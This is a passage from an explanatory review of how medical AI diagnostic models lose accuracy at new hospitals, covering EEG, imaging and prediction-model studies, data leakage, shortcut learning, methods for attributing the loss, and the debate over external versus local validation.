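CRCC is designed to stop a model from using the recording site as a cue for diagnosis. During training, it makes features more similar for people with the same diagnosis at different sites, and less similar for people with different diagnoses at the same site. It also penalises features that reveal the site, with separate penalties for patients and controls, which should preserve more information about depression than a single penalty would.

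Leaving out the cross-site pairing raised balanced accuracy at the training sites from 0.832 to 0.847 but lowered it at Site 1 from 0.645 to 0.604. At Site 5, the more careful test, CRCC scored 0.56 with eyes open and 0.67 with eyes closed. Site 5 had only 60 people, so the 95 percent interval extends about 0.12 either side of each score, and only the eyes-closed score is clearly better than guessing.

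### Parkinson's disease in five cohorts

Rasmussen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers*, tested whether training on more cohorts helps, using an ordinary convolutional network without pretraining. They used recordings of 285 people from five American cohorts, training the network on every combination of one to four cohorts and testing it on each cohort left out, for 75 tests in total. The table compares the average accuracy with all channels to the accuracy of giving everyone the more common diagnosis.

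| Test cohort | People | With Parkinson's | More common diagnosis for everyone | One training cohort | Three training cohorts | Four training cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 56 | 27 | 52% | 57% | 71% | 57% |
| Iowa | 122 | 81 | 66% | 70% | 71% | 77% |
| San Diego | 31 | 15 | 52% | 62% | 63% | 65% |
| Oregon | 59 | 38 | 64% | 67% | 69% | 73% |
| South Dakota | 17 | 13 | 76% | 82% | 90% | 82% |

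Networks trained on one cohort were only 3 to 10 percentage points better than the trivial rule. In New Mexico, they correctly identified 92 percent of the patients but also misclassified about three quarters of the healthy people as patients. Average accuracy across the five cohorts was 68 percent with one training cohort, 73 percent with three and 71 percent with four. More varied training data probably helped, but adding cohorts also increased the number of training patients, and each result with four cohorts comes from a single run.

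The study's main result is 94.1 percent accuracy on the held-out South Dakota cohort, using three training cohorts and only eight selected channels. That cohort has 17 people, 13 of them ill, so labelling everyone ill would be 76 percent accurate. The researchers also report that transfer between cohorts depends on its direction, with some cohorts easy to test on and others hard. Case mix explains part of this pattern, since accuracy was highest in the cohorts with the largest share of patients.

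A classifier could also identify the cohort from the network's features, usually with more than 90 percent accuracy. The researchers describe performance within each cohort as strong but include no table of those results, so it is unclear how much performance drops between cohorts.

### From Montreal to Brno

In *Foundation Models for Epileptogenic Zone Identification in Drug-Resistant Epilepsy*, Ho, Lai and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model meant to find the brain tissue that surgeons should remove to stop a patient's seizures. They used almost 105,000 minutes of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 30 patients in Montreal, then tested the model on patients from Brno in the Czech Republic.

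No one can observe the correct answer directly, so the researchers looked at patients who had no more seizures after surgery. They measured precision, the share of contacts flagged by the model that lay in the removed tissue or within three contacts of it. The table gives results for the signal model without the full system's language model.

| Test patients | Training data | Sleep stage | Precision |
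|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 10 patients | Montreal | Deep sleep (N3) | 0.938 |
| Montreal, 10 patients | Montreal | Lighter sleep (N2) | 0.833 |
| Brno, 7 patients | Montreal | Lighter sleep (N2) | 0.567 |
| Brno, 7 patients | Brno | Lighter sleep (N2) | 0.643 |
| Brno, 7 patients | Montreal and Brno | Lighter sleep (N2) | 0.857 |

Brno had no deep-sleep recordings for these patients, so the fair comparison is between 0.833 and 0.567. The hospitals also used different recording systems, sampling rates and electrode types, and the Brno recordings were much shorter.

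The study's summary gives 0.857 as the result on an external dataset, but that model had trained on Brno data, including the test patient's own unlabeled recordings. Only the 0.567 comes from external validation in the sense used here. The higher figure is still useful for judging whether a hospital can adapt the model with its own data. Ho and colleagues estimate that this would take one or two days of computing, which is short compared with the weeks or months of planning before surgery. With only seven patients, a single patient can change the average by up to 0.14, and the 95 percent interval for the adapted model runs from 0.43 to 1.00.

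## How large the loss is and what a loss proves

Reviews of many studies give a better idea than individual cases of how common these failures are. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that had tested deep-learning algorithms on outside images. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81 percent) did at least slightly worse on the external data. They called a change of 0.05 or more modest and one of 0.10 or more substantial. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the full distribution.

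| Change in AUROC on external data | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 | 1% |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 | 3% |
| Change of less than 0.05 either way | 40 | 47% |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

Chance could explain some of these changes, because the external datasets were usually smaller than the ones used for development. If a model's true AUROC is 0.80, the 95 percent interval extends about 0.06 either side in a test on 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and 0.14 with 20 of each. But chance should produce about as many rises as falls, and performance fell by 0.05 or more for 42 algorithms and rose by that much for only four. Most of the larger falls therefore have some other cause, possibly an internal score that was too high.

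Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic that predicted the loss. The characteristics they examined included the size of the development dataset and the number of institutions in it, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. The algorithms covered many diseases and body parts, so the review could easily have missed a moderate benefit from adding hospitals to the development dataset.

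A rise in performance can also mislead. The largest rise came from a public set of breast ultrasound images that the reviewers said contained "very straightforward examples". A shortcut can also work in both datasets, as happened with the covid-19 models.

An earlier review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found 77 studies from 2015 to 2019 whose internal and external results could be compared. Performance fell by an average of 6 percent on external data, with changes ranging from a 4 percent rise to a 44 percent fall.

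### How often researchers test models elsewhere

Those 77 studies came from a pool of 535, so about one in seven reported a usable external comparison. More recent reviews of narrower fields give similar or lower figures. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, found external validation in seven of 44 studies (16 percent). *Risk prediction models for venous thromboembolism in stroke*, from 2026, found no external validation in any of its seven studies of blood clots after a stroke.

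The share of models with external validation also depends on what reviewers count. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review of models for infections in dialysis patients, reports external validation for only one of seven models (14 percent) under its strict definition and three (43 percent) under a broader one.

*Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2021) cites a count of medical AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, fewer than a third of which had a reported test at more than one site. The figure is now five years old, and a test at several sites is not necessarily external, since the same sites may have supplied the training data.

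### A model that coped with new scanners and one that did not

Some models do stay accurate on outside data. *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI* (Hindsholm, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans from one Copenhagen hospital, which used seven scanners from three manufacturers. The researchers measured its agreement with human experts by the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their volumes, so a perfect match scores 1.

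The researchers left each scanner's data out of training in turn and tested the resulting network on that scanner. None of the seven networks did significantly worse than the one trained on all the scanners. The patients all came from the same hospital, so the test isolates the effect of the equipment better than most comparisons between hospitals. But each scanner had only 15 test patients, too few to rule out a modest loss.

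Another network, HD-MS-Lesions, was trained on 334 patients scanned with a standard protocol. Its Dice score was 0.88 on its developers' test set and 0.57 in Copenhagen. Hindsholm and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of variety in its training data. But when they used only a tenth of their own training data, patients from a single scanner gave slightly better results than patients from all seven, which complicates this explanation.

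In the second example, performance depended on the centre. In *Performance Test of a Well-Trained Model for Meningioma Segmentation*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2023) tested a network that outlines meningiomas, a common type of brain tumour, at four centres in Sichuan, China. The network had been trained on data from 735 patients at Centre A. Centres A and B used a detailed three-dimensional scan, while C and D used a faster, lower-resolution scan that suppresses the signal from fat. The table gives Dice scores.

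| Centre | Scanning method | Original network | Adapted with unlabelled local scans | Retrained with labelled local scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Detailed | 0.887 | – | – |
| B | Detailed | 0.874 | – | – |
| C | Fat-suppressed | 0.631 | 0.842 | 0.899 |
| D | Fat-suppressed | 0.649 | 0.855 | 0.886 |

The loss corresponded to differences in scanning method, not institution. Centre C is a branch of the hospital that supplied the training data, yet the network did worse there than at Centre B, a separate hospital in another city. The same group of neuroradiologists outlined the tumours from all four centres, so different labelling is an unlikely cause. Retrained networks did as well at C and D as the original had at A, so the tumours there were not much harder to outline.

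The recording conditions are therefore by far the most likely cause. The exact scores should be read with some caution, though, because the adapted and retrained networks were tested on only about 31 patients at Centre C and 16 at Centre D, and the published confidence interval for Centre A does not contain the centre's own score.

### Other explanations for a gap

Few studies can rule out as many alternative explanations as this one. The table lists the main explanations for a gap between internal and external performance, and a way to check each one.

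| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage between patients | Repeat the internal test with each person in only one set | The internal score falls |
| Choosing the best of many models | Test the chosen model on untouched patients from the original site | The score falls without a change of site |
| Different labelling | Ask the same experts to relabel samples from both sites | The gap narrows |
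| Case mix | Match the patients on age, severity and other illnesses | The gap narrows |
| Harder cases or poorer data at the new site | Train a model there and test it on other patients there | The local model does no better |
| Recording conditions | Record the same patients on both devices, or change one setting at a time | A gap appears with the same patients |

More than one cause may contribute to the loss, and some checks are ambiguous. For example, a local model may do badly only because it had too little training data.

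#### An internal score that was too high

Young and colleagues sorted the 44 Alzheimer's studies by risk of leakage, based mainly on whether scans from one person could appear in both the training and test sets.

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Reported accuracy | Studies with external validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 66–90% | 5 |
| Moderate or unclear | 11 | 85–96% | 2 |
| High | 6 | 95–99% | 0 |

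These studies used different data and tasks, so leakage may not account for the whole difference. Better evidence comes from a study that tried both methods, where accuracy fell from 94 to 66 percent when the researchers kept patients in the training set out of the test set. If they had tested only the leaky version and then measured 66 percent at another hospital, the 28-point drop would have looked like a failure to transfer, even though testing on new patients at the original hospital would have shown the same drop.

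Brookshire and colleagues' leaky Alzheimer's test on EEG data would have been misleading in the same way. They also describe a data-mining competition in which a patient's ID number predicted breast cancer, possibly because the organisers had merged records from different institutions. Keeping each patient's data in either the training set or the test set would not have removed that cue, since the ID numbers differed between groups of patients.

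Leakage can also occur before training. Suppose researchers calculate thousands of EEG measures and keep the ten that best separate patients from controls, using everyone in the dataset. Some of the ten will separate the test patients partly by chance, which inflates the test result. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* found leakage of this kind in every study that selected features. Only eight of the studies it reviewed (22 percent) had at least one analysis free of leakage.

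Practice may be improving. Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 67 percent in 2016–2019 to 10 percent in 2022–2023, although the earlier period contained only three studies. The error still occurs. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* (Chen, Liu and Cheng, 2026) describes a comparison of 15 network designs on 3,134 brain scans from 639 people, in which the developers split the data by scan, so the same person could appear in both training and testing.

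Even without leakage, choosing the best of several models by their test scores inflates the chosen model's score. Suppose ten networks have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set is small enough that each result has a standard error of 0.03. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.846 on average. On outside data it will return to about 0.80. That loss is just short of Yu and colleagues' modest category, even though nothing about the new site caused it. The effect is smaller in practice because networks tested on the same patients tend to make similar errors.

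#### Different labels and different patients

Experts often disagree about the correct answer. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and were unanimous on only 52. A model trained on one group's labels will appear to make more mistakes when another group judges it.

Differences in labelling can change a model's score even when the hospital and scanners stay the same. The multiple sclerosis network had a Dice score of 0.82 on the tuning patients and 0.68 on the test patients. For the tuning patients, staff had corrected outlines drawn by an early version of the network, whereas a specialist drew the test patients' outlines by hand. HD-MS-Lesions, which had no part in the labelling, scored only 0.05 lower on the test patients than on the tuning patients. This supports the researchers' view that the two labelling methods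 caused part of the network's drop.

Van Calster and colleagues report on the effect of case mix in 104 models of cardiovascular disease. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the external data, which came from clinical trials. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss arose because the trial patients resembled each other more than the development patients did. The remaining loss of 0.08 could come from overfitting, different measurements or anything else in the table.

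### Matching the X-rays at two hospitals

Wu and colleagues tried to divide the loss among several causes. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax in three of the public X-ray collections discussed earlier: ChestX-ray14 from the NIH, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston. They then tested each network on the other two collections. To see how much a factor such as age mattered, they resampled the external images to match the age distribution of the internal test set and measured how much of the loss disappeared.

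The order of matching affects how much of the gap each factor appears to explain, because factors overlap. In a made-up case, matching the X-ray view alone closes 0.05 of the gap, matching other illnesses alone closes 0.03, and matching both closes 0.06. The view contributes 0.05 if matched first and 0.03 if matched second, an average of 0.04. The other illnesses contribute 0.03 if matched first and 0.01 if matched second, an average of 0.02. These averages are called Shapley values, and they add up to the total effect, here 0.06. With more factors, the method averages over every possible order.

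| Trained on | Tested on | Internal AUROC | External AUROC | Loss from X-ray view | Loss from other illnesses | Unexplained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Boston | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.884 | 0.749 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| Boston | NIH | 0.895 | 0.844 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.895 | 0.836 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.897 | 0.852 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
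| Stanford | Boston | 0.897 | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.031 |

On average, the recorded factors accounted for 27 percent of the loss, with a maximum of 60 percent for the NIH network in Boston. Age, sex and image shape explained almost none of it. Whether an X-ray was frontal or from the side mattered only for the NIH networks, probably because the NIH collection contains only frontal X-rays.

The unexplained part includes every factor that the collections did not all record, such as equipment settings, severity of disease and differences in labelling, so it does not measure the scanner's influence. Wu and colleagues mention an informal estimate that labelling errors may affect up to 15 percent of the Boston labels. An explained part can also be ambiguous, because the view depends on both the hospital's equipment and how ill the patient is.

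Balancing the data for a single suspected shortcut gives a more specific answer. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see in an X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, whether or not the lung was collapsed. The networks also performed differently on men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. Comparing only the sexes might have led the researchers to look for an anatomical cause.

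### Estimating the loss without outside data

Matching requires data from a second site. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate the external result from the original dataset alone. They randomly rearrange the pixels of each X-ray, the time points of each heart recording or the letters and words of each text. No expert could diagnose anything from the result, but it keeps the overall distribution of values, such as the proportion of dark and bright pixels, which often depends on the device. They then train a new model on the shuffled data. If it still predicts the disease, they take its advantage over chance as a measure of the shortcuts available and subtract it from the normal score:

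estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − (shuffled AUROC − 0.5)

| Data | Trained on | Tested on | Internal | Shuffled | Estimated external | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Boston | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays | Stanford | Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Chest X-rays | Boston and NIH | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Covid-19 X-rays | Public collection | Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
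| CT scans for lung scarring | Diagnostic scans, Toronto | Radiotherapy scans, Toronto | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Electrocardiograms | Public German collection | Nizhny Novgorod | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | Public collection | Jordan | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries | Boston | Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Across the study's 11 comparisons, the estimate was off from the actual result by about 0.05 on average, while the internal score was off by 0.17. The estimate was closer in eight comparisons. The other three all involved networks trained at least partly on Stanford X-rays, whose scores fell little on X-rays from elsewhere.

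The researchers also tested the shuffled models on shuffled data from the second site, where their average AUROC was 0.52. Almost nothing those models had learned worked there, which supports the idea that they had learned shortcuts but doesn't prove that the normal models used the same ones. A network may leave an available shortcut unused when the disease is easier to detect, as the hip-fracture network from Adelaide did.

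The formula also assumes that the distribution of values contains no real sign of disease. This is doubtful for the electrocardiograms, where the estimate was 0.18 too low. One of the two diagnoses was hypertrophy, an enlarged heart muscle, which often produces larger voltages that remain after shuffling. Consistent with this, the shuffled electrocardiogram model scored 0.60 at the second site, the highest of any.

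The method has the opposite weakness for shortcuts that depend on position. Moving a marker from one corner to another leaves the proportion of bright pixels unchanged, so the shuffled model can't detect the move and the estimate will be too high. Ong Ly and colleagues therefore warn that their estimate is not a lower limit. The method also gives one number for every hospital, although the Boston network scored 0.73 at Stanford and 0.76 at the NIH. It is most useful as a warning before a developer has found outside data, and it can't replace a test on that data.

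### The dispute over external validation

Researchers disagree about the value of external tests. Marconi and Cabitza consider them essential and argue that developers and reviewers should no longer treat them as optional. In their view, only data from institutions not involved in training can show whether a model works elsewhere.

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing external validation with "recurring local validation". They object that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they represent the hospitals that will use the model. A good AUROC also doesn't show that the model improves care. Many models use information about how a hospital works, such as when staff order tests, and they think such models should not be expected to work everywhere. They would question how a model that predicts readmission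 could perform equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

Under their proposal, each hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", recording the predictions without showing them to doctors, and uses the results to adjust the model. After the model goes into use, the hospital keeps checking the model's performance and updates it when necessary.

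Their main example is the first Epic sepsis model, which failed in independent tests. But the University of Michigan's study was both an external validation of Epic's model and a local validation for the hospital, so both sides can cite it. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) combines the two ideas by recommending external validation on local data from the population the model will serve.

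Researchers still disagree about how much a prospective user can learn from results at other hospitals. Youssef and colleagues argue that no one has a validated way to measure whether two populations are similar enough, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. The membership model of Debray and colleagues addresses how to measure similarity between populations but can miss these other differences.

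Defenders of external validation can reply that testing a model at many hospitals shows how much its performance varies, which no single hospital can learn from its own data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 patient groups from 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, with a 95 percent prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new group. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths could range from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital considering the model would learn that it probably ranks patients usefully but its predicted risks need local correction.

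Small hospitals may also have too few patients to run an adequate test alone. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. If 2 percent of a hospital's patients have the disease, the hospital needs 5,000 patients to reach 100 cases.

The best reason to test a model repeatedly is that medicine changes. EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery, and researchers tracked its predictions across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1 percent of patients died and the model predicted 5.6 percent. By 2011, deaths had fallen to 2.8 percent while the prediction had risen to 7.6 percent. Even a perfect external validation in 2001 could not have prevented this growing overestimate. As with the kidney injury models, the AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only how well the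 model ranked patients by risk would have missed the problem.

As long as a hospital keeps the same scanners, local validation, like temporal validation, favors a model that relies on them. Repeated checks should reveal the failure once the scanners change, but possibly only after it has affected patients. A test at a hospital with other equipment could reveal the dependence beforehand.

The second weakness arises because a useful model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it predicts a 40 percent risk of death for each of 100 patients, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 patients die, so the model appears to overestimate risk twofold. If the hospital retrains the model on those results, it may learn that such patients are safe without extra treatment, the same error the pneumonia model made with asthma. Silent mode avoids this problem at first, but monitoring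 the model once it is in use does not.

Van Calster and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that no model is validated once and for all. They recommend tests at many sites, a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. They also question journals that require an external validation with every new model, since this may encourage researchers to publish one favourable result. Their position fits the evidence best, because a hospital needs its own data to decide whether to use a model, but those data may not show whether the model depends on local recording conditions.

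### What an informative external test reports

Two recent guidelines cover such tests. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists what studies of prediction models should report, and PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers judge a study's risk of bias and whether it applies to their own patients. They extend the older TRIPOD and PROBAST to machine learning. Readers need the details below to tell what caused a loss, although following the guidelines cannot make a poor test informative.

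The report should name each site and describe its patients, devices, settings and file processing, along with who assigned the labels and how. Wu and colleagues could explain almost none of the loss between Boston and Stanford, partly because the two collections shared so little of this information. Researchers should also state whether they used any data from these sites in training.

Researchers should fix the alarm threshold before they see the external results. If they choose it afterwards, the sensitivity and specificity describe a model partly fitted to the new site. They can report results with a locally adjusted threshold separately, which shows how much of the loss a hospital could repair without retraining.

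External validations often report calibration incompletely or not at all. Of the nine in *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults*, only one reported it in any form. All seven studies in the stroke review reported some measure of calibration, but none gave the slope or intercept.

Every result also needs a confidence interval. Some researchers declare a model validated if the external interval contains the original AUROC, a rule that Van Calster and colleagues reject as unscientific. The rule also favours small studies, because the interval from a handful of patients is so wide that it will contain almost any value. It is better to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and recruit enough patients to detect it.

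Researchers should give results for each site and device as well as the average. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26 percent of the tumours were malignant at specialist cancer centres and 10 percent elsewhere. Every model had a higher AUROC at the cancer centres, so a pooled figure would have overstated their performance at the other hospitals.
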